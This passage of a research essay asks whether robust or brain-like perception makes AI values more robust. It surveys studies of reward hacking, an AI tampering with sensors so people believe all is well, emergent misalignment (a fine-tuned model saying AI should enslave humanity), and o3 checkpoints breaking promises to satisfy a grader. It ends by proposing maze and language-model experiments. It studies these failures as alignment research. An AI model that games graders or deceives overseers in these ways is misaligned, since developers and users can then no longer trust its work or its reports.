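Activity in those directions then no longer affects the score. This change alone made the repaired models resist hacking better than the originals, and they kept their general ability. The network already represented the signs of hacking, and the fault lay partly in how those signs affected the score.

### Learning faces and maximising them

How much these errors matter depends on how a system uses what it has learned. Katja Grace's earlier comparison between values and faces led to a dispute about this. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she returned to the comparison with pictures from a website that generates faces of people who do not exist. Almost none had anything blatantly wrong with them, although she once saw a face made of neon green goo. She sees little reason to think small mistakes about values would be disastrous.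 People's values also differ, so an AI could be slightly wrong and still fall within the human range.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, accept that errors are harmless if they are small everywhere. Suppose a learned value $U'$ differs from the true value $U$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in every situation. Let $s'$ be the situation that $U'$ rates highest, and $s^*$ the one that is truly best. Then

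$$U(s')\ \ge\ U'(s')-\varepsilon\ \ge\ U'(s^*)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ U(s^*)-2\varepsilon,$$

so the system's choice is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best. They worry about a different pattern, in which the learned value is nearly perfect in familiar cases and completely wrong in others. Their example is an AI that tampers with every sensor so that people believe all is well. A reward model trained on human approval could score that outcome highly, because people looking at the sensors would approve.

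They also think the face generator performs the wrong task. It learns to produce typical faces from plenty of examples, whereas a system meant to outperform people has no examples of the performance it is supposed to reach. The obvious alternative is to search for whatever a learned evaluator scores highest, but the image a face detector rates as most face-like is not a face.

Defenders of Grace's argument answer that nobody has to use a network that way. Modern image generators combine a learned model of realistic pictures with a request for a certain kind of picture, and the results are usually fine. A planner could likewise sample from realistic plans that its value function rates as good. An agent also doesn't have to seek whatever most strongly activates its own concepts. Someone who wants friends, for example, does not usually look for whatever would produce the strongest possible feeling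 of friendship.

The value function with rare large errors shows the limits of this defence. If a planner draws at random from all options that score above 2, about 4% of its choices will be disastrous. If it draws only from options that score above 4, about 97% will be disastrous, because so few good options score that high. Requiring an extremely high score therefore has much the same effect as searching for the maximum, even if the planner only samples. A commenter on Zack M. Davis's *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), an essay about adversarial examples, describes the same problem in a video game. If random button presses almost never beat the first boss, a model trained on a million random runs has learned nothing about what winning runs look like, so a request for one takes it outside its training data.

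Grace is right that networks can learn intricate concepts from examples, and this undermines the older worry that a designer would leave something out. But her evidence comes from typical cases, so it supports trusting a learned value only where a system stays close to them. Jenner and Treutlein's argument is stronger when a system must do much better than any example. They do not show that every useful system has to optimise that hard, and Gao's curves suggest that moderate optimisation against an imperfect reward can help.

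### Whether training can iron out the errors

Davis asks whether better training could remove the errors before a search finds them. The essay describes an experiment in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, in a space with many dimensions. After a million training examples, the network made no mistakes in 10 million tests. Yet its boundary was in the wrong place along most directions, so it would misclassify some points. A person would have needed far fewer examples to notice the two distances from the centre.

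The "squiggles" in the title come from a 2018 disagreement between the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected learned functions to contain strange errors that a powerful intelligence could find, and thought no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them. Christiano guessed that classifying every slightly altered image correctly takes a bigger network and more data than classifying most of them correctly, and that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both.

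Davis cautiously sides with Christiano, citing the experiment in which Gaziv and colleagues used adversarially trained networks to change what people saw. When an attack on a network also works on people, the two are probably relying on similar features. But Yudkowsky has some support on the computing required. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human robustness with the methods they studied would take an enormous amount of it, even for tiny images.

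Several commenters under the essay doubted that success in vision would carry over. One thought adversarial training only treated symptoms. Another pointed out that very large vision models now rely mostly on shape. One model did so 87% of the time, compared with 96% for people. The first commenter replied that this had taken a decade or more and that size alone might not explain it. Someone else mentioned KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself and is still vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Go programs receive the exact position of every stone, so degraded vision is unlikely to explain this vulnerability.

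The most serious objection in the thread is that adversarial training would be hard to apply to learned values. Researchers have to specify which changes an attacker may make, but an AI that can reshape the world might change almost anything. They also have to know the right answer for each altered case, and a new situation has no original whose label they could reuse. They would have to ask people how good each situation is, which would be slow and expensive. This also assumes that the search for adversarial cases would not find situations that people themselves misjudge.

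### Whether human values have adversarial inputs

In a LessWrong thread on *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, a commenter feared that a superintelligence could exploit the "virtue detector" areas of a person's brain. In the commenter's scenario, the person would feel surrounded by extraordinary virtue, but other people would not see it, and a network trained to recognise virtue would not detect it either.

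Guo and colleagues' attack on monkey neurons gives this some basis, because altered pictures could excite recording sites more than the sites' preferred category of object did. To the commenter, the altered dogs still looked like dogs. But these sites respond to objects, and the experiment does not show that a picture could do the same to neurons that respond to the value of juice, or that a person's moral judgement would change as a result. Gaziv's experiments come closer because people did change their answers, but those people were naming animals, not judging right and wrong.

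The commenter also wondered whether errors would average out if the superintelligence had to satisfy the virtue detectors of 100 people at once. They would to the extent that people's errors are independent. If each person's judgement has an error variance of $\nu$ and any two people's errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average error among $k$ people is

$$\nu\left(\frac{1-\rho}{k}+\rho\right).$$

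Averaging over 100 people cuts the variance to 1% of its original size if their errors are independent, but only to about 31% if the errors have a correlation of 0.3. At that correlation, adding more people could never bring it below 30%. Gaziv's images changed the answers of people in general, though they weren't made for anyone in particular, so people share at least some errors.

People have a defence that a vision network lacks. A commenter under Davis's essay argued that people cope with unfamiliar situations through language, reflection, deliberate experiment and learning from one another more than through their visual systems. Someone overwhelmed by a sense of virtue could ask a friend who didn't share the feeling, and might come to distrust it. Better eyesight would not provide that check. But a superintelligence could also try to influence the friend, and none of these experiments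 tested how well people's considered judgements would withstand that.

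## Evidence from language models

Researchers can test the argument more directly with language models by trying to make a model more brain-like and then measuring its moral judgements.

### Training on brain scans of moral judgement

The closest published test is *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (Karpov, Cho and colleagues, 2024). This is the study that Mineault and colleagues mention in their roadmap, and it found no effect. The four models tested had 108 million to 864 million parameters and were all of a type that classifies text and does not converse. The brain data came from an earlier experiment in which people read short scenarios in a scanner and rated how moral or immoral each action was.

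Karpov and colleagues added an output layer to each model and trained the model to predict activity in 1,024 brain regions. They also trained the models on ETHICS, a set of moral questions, either alone or together with the scans. They then measured brain similarity as the correlation between predicted and actual activity for scenarios left out of the fitting. The table shows their averages for the three models with reported brain scores.

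| Model | Brain similarity before training | Brain similarity after ETHICS and scans | Accuracy after ETHICS alone (%) | Accuracy after ETHICS and scans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.217 | 0.213 | 59.2 | 62.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.173 | 0.156 | 79.0 | 80.6 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 0.271 | 0.273 | 64.1 | 52.9 |

Neither measure reliably improved. But the training did not make the models more brain-like, so the experiment cannot show how becoming more brain-like would affect a model's moral judgement.

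The accuracy figures are also too noisy to reveal a modest benefit. Repeated runs of RoBERTa-large on ETHICS alone ranged from about 50%, the level of guessing, to about 92%. Only four runs of that model also used the scans, and so few runs could easily miss a true gain of several percentage points.

Karpov and colleagues included visual areas as a control, expecting no improvement there, but the models predicted activity in areas linked to moral reasoning no better than in the visual areas. What the models shared with the brains was therefore probably not specific to moral judgement. The researchers conclude that the field needs more data. In vision, training networks on recordings from inside monkeys' brains did make them more brain-like, so the general method can work when the recordings are good enough.

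Even a clear success would have been stronger evidence of knowledge than of motivation, because a classifier that labels theft as wrong never has to choose between stealing an item and not having it.

### Brain-likeness and linguistic competence

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, succeeded in changing how brain-like a model is. They worked with BERT, GPT-2 and a Llama model with a billion parameters, and with brain scans of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* or stories from a radio show. Each model trained on the same text with two output layers, one for predicting words and one for predicting the readers' brain activity. The total loss was

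$$\mathcal{L}=0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{language}}+10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{brain}}.$$

To make a model less brain-like, Merlin and Toneva reversed the training signal that passed from the brain-predicting layer to the rest of the network. That layer was still trained to predict brain activity, while the network beneath it learned representations that made that prediction harder. The language term in the training loss kept the model good at predicting words.

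The comparison model went through the same procedure with the scans in shuffled order. Shuffling broke the link between text and brain activity, so the training had no real relationship to remove and the model stayed about as brain-like as before. The researchers compared a pair of models only if the two predicted words about equally well and differed significantly in brain similarity. Karpov's models would have failed this kind of check.

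Merlin and Toneva then tested what information about language each model's representations contained, using more than 200 data sets on grammar, meaning, reasoning and other topics. Overall, the less brain-like models did significantly worse. The effect was clear for BERT and Llama, fell just short of significance for GPT-2 with the *Harry Potter* scans, and was inconsistent for GPT-2 with the radio stories, where the procedure had removed less of the brain similarity. A third set of models, trained to predict brain activity better, beat the comparison models in every setting and the original, unmodified models in most.

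This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers intervened on brain similarity and competence changed. The change still has a fairly ordinary explanation. Activity in a reader's language areas depends on the grammar and meaning of the text, so a network that discards whatever predicts this activity will discard some information about both. Shuffled scans do not control for this, because failing to predict noise does not remove information about grammar. A useful further control would remove an equal amount of linguistic information, chosen without reference to the brain.

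On either reading, Merlin and Toneva's results are about competence. They did not measure values, and they selected brain regions for their role in language, not in reward or choice. They note in their introduction that researchers think brain-like language models may be safer, but a model that is better at grammar could use that skill equally well to comfort someone or to deceive them. Their matched models would be well suited to testing values.

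### How training on one value changes others

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured values directly to study how they generalise. They started from 66 values in the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. They trained a separate copy of a model on each of 49 of these values, then measured how far each copy's choices had moved towards or away from each of the 66. They repeated this with four base models and two training methods, one using pairs of better and worse answers and the other using only examples of good answers.

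Liu and colleagues measured values using 11,188 scenarios in which two values support different actions. Another language model judged how well the chosen action fitted each value. This is closer to a test of motivation than ETHICS is, because the model being tested has to give up one value to serve another.

Suppose a model's average score on value $v_2$ is $a$ before training on value $v_1$ and $a'$ afterwards, where 1 means that its choices always fit $v_2$. The effect of the training is

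$$G(v_1,v_2)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a'\ge a,\\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a'<a.\end{cases}$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 covers half the distance to a perfect score, so $G$ is 0.5. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 loses half the original score, so $G$ is −0.5. The results form a table with 49 rows for the trained values and 66 columns for the measured ones, which shows which values support or undermine each other in training.

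The researchers then tried to predict this table before any of the training took place. One approach converts the written description of each value into a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and assumes that values with similar descriptions will affect each other. Another approach looks inside the model. It averages the model's internal activity $h$ over answers that support a value and over answers that oppose it, and takes the difference:

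$$p_v=\overline{h}_{\text{supporting }v}-\overline{h}_{\text{opposing }v}.$$

Two values count as similar if their differences point in similar directions. The best methods based on internal activity had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, while written descriptions had a correlation of 0.05, which is almost useless.

A similarity measure could not have reached a correlation of 1, because similarity is the same in both directions and the effects of training are not. For example, training on honesty might raise kindness by more than training on kindness raises honesty. Liu and colleagues put the highest possible correlation at 0.89. Squaring the correlations shows that 0.45 accounts for about 20% of the variation in rank, and 0.89 would account for about 79%.

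Values therefore seem to have their own structure in these models, which is hard to infer from their names. This structure was also fairly consistent. Liu and colleagues compared the pattern of similarities between values across models and training methods and found an average correlation of 0.84. They used the same approach to sort 266 values from real conversations into four groups, which matched the effects of training better than two existing classifications did.

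The word "representational" could mislead here, because much of the advantage came from using behaviour instead of definitions. The network that had processed the descriptions did substantially better when it received example answers for and against each value. Using internal activity improved the results further, but that activity was recorded while the model was applying the value. As with the human similarity ratings that Wynn and colleagues used, the representation may predict values well because it already contains them.

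This result poses a difficulty for the argument that robust perception is evidence of robust values. To predict how a value would spread, Liu and colleagues had to examine how the model acted on values. They did not test whether its ability to read damaged or unfamiliar text also predicted the spread, and their results give no reason to think it would.

They did find a link to a different kind of robustness. They trained one model on each of 64 sets of six values, and defined a set's coherence as the average similarity among its 15 pairs. They then inserted text into a conversation to make it appear that the model had already acted against its values, and checked whether it returned to them. Models trained on more coherent sets resisted this better, with a correlation of 0.43. When coherence was calculated from descriptions, the correlation was only 0.12 and not statistically significant.

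Coherence may not be the cause. Training on six similar values gives a model more practice at much the same thing, so it may have learned one broad tendency more thoroughly than another model learned six unrelated ones. Even so, the difference in robustness would still come from what the training taught about values, since all 64 models started from the same network.

### Changed values with intact abilities

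Emergent misalignment suggests that training can change a language model's values a great deal without damaging its abilities, which should be hard if values and competence were closely linked. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the narrow task of writing code with security flaws. The model then began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code.

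According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time after the training and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions. The original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions. When asked for philosophical thoughts, the trained model sometimes answered that AI should enslave humanity. This answer is on topic and grammatical, so the model had evidently kept its command of language.

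In a control experiment in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an earlier paper on the same effect, Betley and colleagues gave the insecure code a harmless purpose, such as teaching a class about security. Training on this version did not cause the misalignment. The model learned to produce the same kind of flawed code in both cases, but only the original data suggested an intention to harm the user.

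This resembles the problem of the coin and the wall, because examples of secretly insecure code are consistent with both a narrow habit of writing flawed programs and a broad willingness to harm people. The model moved some way towards the second. According to Nature Asia's English summary, it remains unclear how the behaviour spreads from one task to others. However, the spread did not require the model to misread anything.

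Training on good values can also have unexpected effects. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories and give problematic advice. Warmth and accuracy are both desirable, and a designer might not have predicted from their descriptions that increasing one would reduce the other.

### Models that seek reward

Emergent misalignment starts with bad examples, but reward-seeking is a harder problem because it can develop when every example is good. Developers often train language models with a grader, an automated process that scores the models' answers. A model can learn to do the task as intended, or to work out what the grader will reward and do that. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

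*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests whether a model acts to get reward by training two copies of it on different invented documents about what its grader and its developers want. In one version, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The researchers then put both copies in a situation where the model has promised its supervisor something and can finish a coding task only by breaking the promise.

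A model that follows its developers should break the promise more often when, according to the documents, the leadership wants the task done, while a reward-seeker should break it less often. Højmark and colleagues trained the beliefs into the model instead of stating them in the prompt, because a capable model might not believe an odd claim or might recognise it as a test.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a single training run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

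| Version of o3 | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late version favored the grader over the developers far more strongly, and its written reasoning often acknowledged the conflict. It already had an accurate understanding of what the developers wanted, so improving that understanding would not have corrected its choice.

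In 14 coding tests about trivial matters of style, such as whether to use double quotation marks, the model also became more inclined during training to follow the grader over users or developers. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, its preferences changed little. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training that taught it to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

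These results do not show that released models behave this way, since the o3 versions had no safety training. Some reinforcement learning also seems not to have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the finding with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such change. o3 and Olmo 3 differ in too many ways for this comparison to show why the results differed.

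Reward-seeking complicates the most promising remedy from the video games. Moving the coin teaches an agent that the wall is not the goal, but it cannot distinguish an agent that values coins from one that values points, because every coin still earns points. Searching for difficult levels does not help either, because a reward-seeker that reads the scoring correctly gets the best possible score in every level and so has zero regret. Højmark and colleagues make the same point about language models. They add that a model may find reward-seeking strategies more readily as it learns more about its own situation, so on their account perceptiveness could make the problem worse.

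### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Varied training may even encourage reward-seeking. To see why, it helps to know how a trait spreads during reinforcement learning when nothing rewards it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in the average level of a trait $s$ after an update is

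$$\Delta\bar{s}=\mathrm{Cov}(w,s),$$

where $w$ is the new probability of a response divided by its old probability. If responses with the trait tend to become more likely, the trait spreads, whatever the reason for their success. The paper illustrates this with a simulated learner that chooses among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. The reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action. Traits that were correlated with that quality became more common although they did not appear in the reward, and traits with a negative correlation became rarer.

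Suppose half of a model's answers involve thinking about the grader. Those answers succeed 60% of the time and the others 50%. If an update multiplies each kind's share of answers by $w$, its success rate divided by the average success rate, then $w$ is $0.60/0.55=1.09$ for the first kind and $0.50/0.55=0.91$ for the second. The first kind's share rises from 50% to about 54.5% after one update and to about 86% after ten, even though the reward has no term for thinking about graders.

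Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Varied training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* (2026) proposes, based on a simplified mathematical model, that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely.

The numbers from the example show how this could happen. Suppose every useful strategy starts in 1% of answers, and each update in an environment where it works multiplies its odds by 1.2. If 100 updates are split evenly between two environments, a habit that works in only one of them gets 50 updates, enough to raise its share to about 99%. If the updates are split across 50 environments, each specialised habit gets two and reaches only about 1.4%. Thinking about the grader helps in every environment, so it gets all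 100 updates in both cases. This assumes that a general strategy learned in one environment carries over fully to the others, which may not happen in real models.

In the model from *Physics of RL*, the rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied training has to be before that reasoning dominates. The relationship is roughly linear on a log-log plot. A low initial tendency to seek reward would then delay the problem without ruling it out.

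Variety should also favour good general strategies over narrow habits. For example, "do what the developers intend" works in every environment with a correct grader. The danger is that variety does not favour this strategy over reward-seeking. When a grader makes mistakes, reward-seeking has the advantage because it earns the reward even where the intended behaviour does not.

### Training that makes values generalise better

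In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) showed that good behaviour can spread too. They wrote realistic conversations that test traits such as truthfulness, fairness, caution about risks and openness to correction. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with these conversations and rewarded answers that showed the traits. A comparison model had the same amount of training without these conversations.

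The new model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests, which covered topics including deception, cheating and medical advice. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the decline was significant on three.

In a harder test of generalisation, Jagadeesh and colleagues used only conversations about health for the 5%. That model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Training on honest medical advice apparently also made the model cheat less on impossible coding tasks. It scored 0.40 on a test of such cheating, where a higher score means less cheating, and the comparison model scored 0.14.

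In the most relevant control, the model trained on the same conversations, but the grader rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. None of ten representative tests improved significantly, whereas seven did with the original reward. The improvement therefore depended on what the training rewarded in varied and difficult situations, not just on exposure to them.

The trained values also held up better against a prompt that opposed them. When Jagadeesh and colleagues told the models to act as a bad medical adviser, the comparison model's average score across five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the new model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. Both models responded about equally well to a prompt that encouraged careful advice, so the training had not made the new model generally unresponsive to instructions.

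They then trained models to give harmful medical advice, which can cause emergent misalignment. A model without any reinforcement learning lost 0.36 on a general test of misalignment, while the new model lost only 0.08. But this comparison cannot separate the effect of the rewarded traits from the effect of reinforcement learning in general, as the researchers acknowledge.

Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B using their own data. They found much weaker effects on other models, which they attribute mainly to the quality of their data and to newer models having less room for improvement.

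AI systems have also begun to find such training methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they largely preserved general ability. They outperformed methods that 28 experienced human researchers developed in up to eight hours each.

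The possibility of reward-seeking makes all of these scores less reassuring, because a model that had become better at guessing what evaluators reward would also do well on many tests of good behaviour. The gains in unrelated areas are still hard to explain as memorised answers. They came from changing what models were trained to do, without making the models more like a brain or better at recognising their inputs.

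## Experiments that would test the link

A direct test of the link between vision and values would vary how brain-like a system is while holding its general ability fixed, and measure both how robustly it perceives and which goal it pursues. No published study appears to have done all of this, though several have done parts.

The closest existing test may be *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026), which links how closely vision-language models resemble early visual cortex to how well they resist sycophantic manipulation, or pressure to agree with the user. But a model can accept a user's false claim because it sees poorly or because its training favoured agreement over accuracy, and only the second reason concerns values. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) connects human-like representations to safety, but in systems that read text, so it does not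 test vision. The Mouse vs. AI competition, which *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* (2026) describes, uses a task that mice also perform and scores agents on visual robustness and similarity to brain activity, but neither score shows which of two possible goals an agent has learned.

Earlier experiments cover other parts of such a test. Brown and Young measured which objects agents preferred but used only one architecture. Jones and colleagues varied the encoder but measured only the agents' performance. Wynn and colleagues varied how human-like a representation was but did not test perception.

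### A maze experiment

The simplified maze that Ramanauskas and Şimşek built would suit a full test. It is five squares by five, with no dead ends, so an agent can always reach one object without crossing another. In most training levels, the agent would earn a reward for reaching a yellow line, behavior that fits both "go to lines" and "go to yellow things". In the remaining levels, it would meet a red line and a yellow gem, and only the object that fits the intended goal would earn a reward.

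These separating levels would make up 0%, 2% or 10% of training, because 2% was enough to help in CoinRun but some of the games that Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied needed about 10%.

Lines should be the intended goal for half the agents and yellow things for the other half. Otherwise, an encoder that happened to make shapes prominent would seem to improve values. This precaution has a useful consequence. Without separating levels, training is identical whichever goal the designers have in mind. If a share $s$ of agents ends up favouring lines and the rest favour yellow, the average share with the intended goal is

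$$\frac{s+(1-s)}{2}=\frac{1}{2}.$$

No encoder, however robust or brain-like, can do better than that. The 0% condition therefore measures only which feature an encoder favours. Any general benefit for values could appear only when training contains some evidence about the right goal.

The researchers would freeze the encoder, so that only the controller, the part that chooses moves, learned from reward. They would compare four kinds of encoder:

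- An ordinary encoder learns to label photographs.
- A V1-fronted encoder starts with the simulated visual cortex from VOneNet. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) adapts this front end to images 64 pixels across, which is also the size that the maze agents receive. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) gives suitable settings, including filters spaced two pixels apart instead of four.
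- A neurally matched encoder learns from brain recordings as well as labels. Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, trained a network to classify images and predict how neurons in monkey V1 responded to them. It coped better with image distortions that it had not met in training.
- An adversarially trained encoder learns from perturbed photographs, with no brain data.

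Testing a second V1-fronted encoder without the simulated noise would help separate the effects of robustness from those of brain-likeness, because the noise gave VOneNet much of its robustness but little of its match to V1. If only the noisy version helped agents learn the intended goal, resemblance to V1 alone would not explain the benefit.

*Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes two more baselines worth copying. A frozen encoder with random connections would show how much the controller can learn without any visual training, and an encoder trained along with the agent would show whether freezing changes the result.

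### What to measure

Researchers can test whether an encoder recognises the goal object by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the encoder's activity whether a line or a gem is present. They would test the probe on scenes that contain each object alone, then add noise, blur and adversarial perturbations to measure perceptual robustness. They should also train a second probe on the controller's activity, because the controller could receive information about an object and discard it, as the CoinRun agent may have done.

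The number of steps an agent takes to reach an object measures its competence. In the simplified maze, trained agents needed about 4 steps on average, while random agents needed 96. Researchers should report the median too, since an agent that solves most mazes quickly but gets stuck in the others can have a mean of 200 and a median of 4.

To measure each agent's goal, experimenters would record which object it reaches first in each of 1,000 unfamiliar mazes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that an agent heading for a line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so they count choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference. Brown and Young also record how often an agent reaches neither object, which keeps them from mistaking inability for a preference.

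An agent's performance can depend heavily on its encoder. In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026), agents with a frozen DINOv2 encoder succeeded 72% of the time at the first level of visual change. Agents trained with the same learning algorithm but with frozen I-JEPA or MAE encoders succeeded at most 47% and 35% of the time, respectively. Another algorithm raised the DINOv2 result to 88%, although the trainable part of the agent also changed size.

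All the maze agents should therefore use the same algorithm and train until they reach the same standard in familiar mazes. But agents with weaker encoders would then train for longer and see more separating levels, so researchers should also compare agents after equal amounts of training. Discarding the incompetent agents could bias the result, because the remaining ones might have unusual preferences.

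### What each hypothesis predicts

| Hypothesis | Preferences without separating levels | Success with 2% separating levels, averaged over both intended goals |
|---|---|---|
| Robust vision protects values | May differ between encoders | All the robust encoders beat the ordinary one |
| Brain-likeness protects values | May differ between encoders | Brain-like encoders beat equally robust encoders that are less brain-like |
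| Encoders only make some features stronger | Differ between encoders | Gains for one intended goal roughly cancel losses for the other |
| Only the training evidence matters | Same for all encoders | Same for all encoders, and higher with 10% separating levels |

Robust vision could help because an agent that clearly distinguishes the line from the gem may learn more from each of the rare levels that separate them. This benefit would depend on having those levels in training.

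To test the brain-likeness hypothesis, researchers would have to measure each encoder's match to V1 instead of relying on its label. Adversarially trained networks often match V1 well, so a good result for them could support either of the first two hypotheses. The noise-free V1 encoder would help distinguish the two, because it should be brain-like without being especially robust.

Earlier maze experiments suggest that the choice of encoder will affect which feature agents favour, but less than the share of separating levels will. A pilot should check that the ordinary encoder gives mixed results at 2%. If nearly all its agents succeed, or nearly all fail, a difference between encoders could be impossible to detect.

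### How many agents the experiment needs

The trained agent has to be the unit of analysis, because agents that differ only in their random seeds can learn different goals. Suppose five of ten agents always choose the line and the other five always choose the gem. If each is tested in 1,000 mazes, the standard error of the share of line choices is about 16 percentage points, because the experiment has sampled only ten agents. Treating the 10,000 choices as independent would wrongly give 0.5 points. Jones and colleagues trained three agents per vision model, which was enough to reveal large losses of ability but would be far too few to compare goals.

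Suppose 50% of agents with the ordinary encoder learn the intended goal, and 60% do with another encoder. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.5(1-0.5)+0.6(1-0.6)]}{(0.6-0.5)^2}\approx 385$$

agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek report about 40 minutes of GPU time per agent, so one group would take about 257 GPU-hours. Four encoders and three shares of separating levels make 12 groups, or 4,620 agents and 3,080 GPU-hours. In the original, more complicated maze, each agent took about 40 GPU-hours, and a single group would need 15,400.

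Experiments of roughly this size are feasible. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) reports training 3,000 CoinRun agents, although each trained for only 150,000 steps. Detecting smaller effects would require many more agents: about 1,560 per group to distinguish 50% from 55%. With 385 per group, a finding of no difference would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, so it could not rule out a modest effect.

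These figures assume that the agents are independent, which they are not if they share an encoder. If all 385 agents in a group used the same V1-fronted encoder, the experiment could show that this particular encoder helped, but not that V1-fronted encoders help in general. Researchers should therefore train many encoders of each kind from different random seeds. If $m$ agents share each encoder and their outcomes have a correlation of $\rho$, the required number of agents grows by a factor of

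$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With ten agents per encoder and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.45. Each group would then need about 560 agents built on 56 encoders. Training the encoders would add to the 373 GPU-hours for the agents.

### Locating the effect by swapping parts

If agents with different encoders learned different goals, researchers would want to know why. A robust encoder might have helped the controller learn the right goal during training, or it might still influence each choice after training by making one object more prominent.

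Swapping encoders between trained agents could distinguish these possibilities. Separately trained networks encode the same scene in different ways, so one agent's controller cannot normally use another agent's encoder. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, solve this problem with a simple translation between the two. They collect pairs of matching observations, called anchors, and use them to fit a map

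$$\tau(h)=Rh+b,$$

where $h$ is the activity of one encoder, and the matrix $R$ and the vector $b$ convert it into approximately what the other encoder would have produced. If $\phi_A$ is the first agent's encoder and $\psi_B$ the second agent's controller, the combined agent responds to an image $x$ with the action

$$\psi_B\big(\tau(\phi_A(x))\big).$$

Neither part needs further training.

Suppose agents with a robust encoder usually go to the line and those with an ordinary encoder usually go to the gem. Researchers could connect the ordinary encoder to a line-seeking controller. If the combined agent still went to the line, the preference would come mainly from what the controller had learned. If it switched to the gem, the preference would depend on how the encoder represented the objects at that moment. Researchers should also connect the robust encoder to a gem-seeking controller,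 because a preference could depend on both parts together.

The anchors need to include lines that aren't yellow and yellow objects that aren't lines. If every anchor contained a yellow line, a map that converted the signal for "yellow" into the signal for "line" could fit them perfectly, and the swap would introduce the same ambiguity the experiment was meant to study. A probe should confirm that information about both objects survives the translation.

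The method works well in some tasks and badly in others. In a car-racing game, Ricciardi and colleagues joined encoders trained on red backgrounds to controllers trained on green ones. The combined agents averaged 157 without a map and 859 with one, and the second score was about the same as that of agents whose parts had trained together. In a spacecraft-landing game, the combined agents did much worse than ordinary ones, perhaps because even a slight mismatch can cause a crash. Mismatches may matter less in a small maze, but each combined agent would still have to pass the competence test. Swapping two encoders of the same kind would show how much the procedure itself changes an agent's choices.

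### A test with language models

A similar experiment could use Merlin and Toneva's matched copies of language models, which predict words about equally well but differ in how brain-like they are. Researchers could train both copies in a pair on the same value in the same way, then test whether the more brain-like copy applies it more reliably.

The training could follow Liu and colleagues, who first taught their models to follow instructions using 19,748 examples chosen to be unrelated to the values under study. They then trained each model on 4,000 pairs of answers in which one answer clearly served a particular value better. To make the goal ambiguous, as in the maze, researchers could have honesty and kindness favour different answers in only 0%, 2% or 10% of the pairs. In the rest, the more honest answer would also be the kinder one. Honesty should be the intended value in half of the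 runs and kindness in the other half.

After training, researchers would test both copies on unfamiliar situations in which honesty and kindness conflict, and on adversarial prompts such as the misleading conversation histories that Liu and colleagues used. They would also use misspelled descriptions of the same situations, as a rough counterpart to tests of perceptual robustness.

As a control, other copies would learn to prefer the longer of two answers with the same content. Wynn and colleagues used text length similarly. If the more brain-like copies also learned this preference better, their advantage would probably come from a general ability to learn. If they had an advantage only with honesty and kindness, brain-likeness might be more specifically connected to values.

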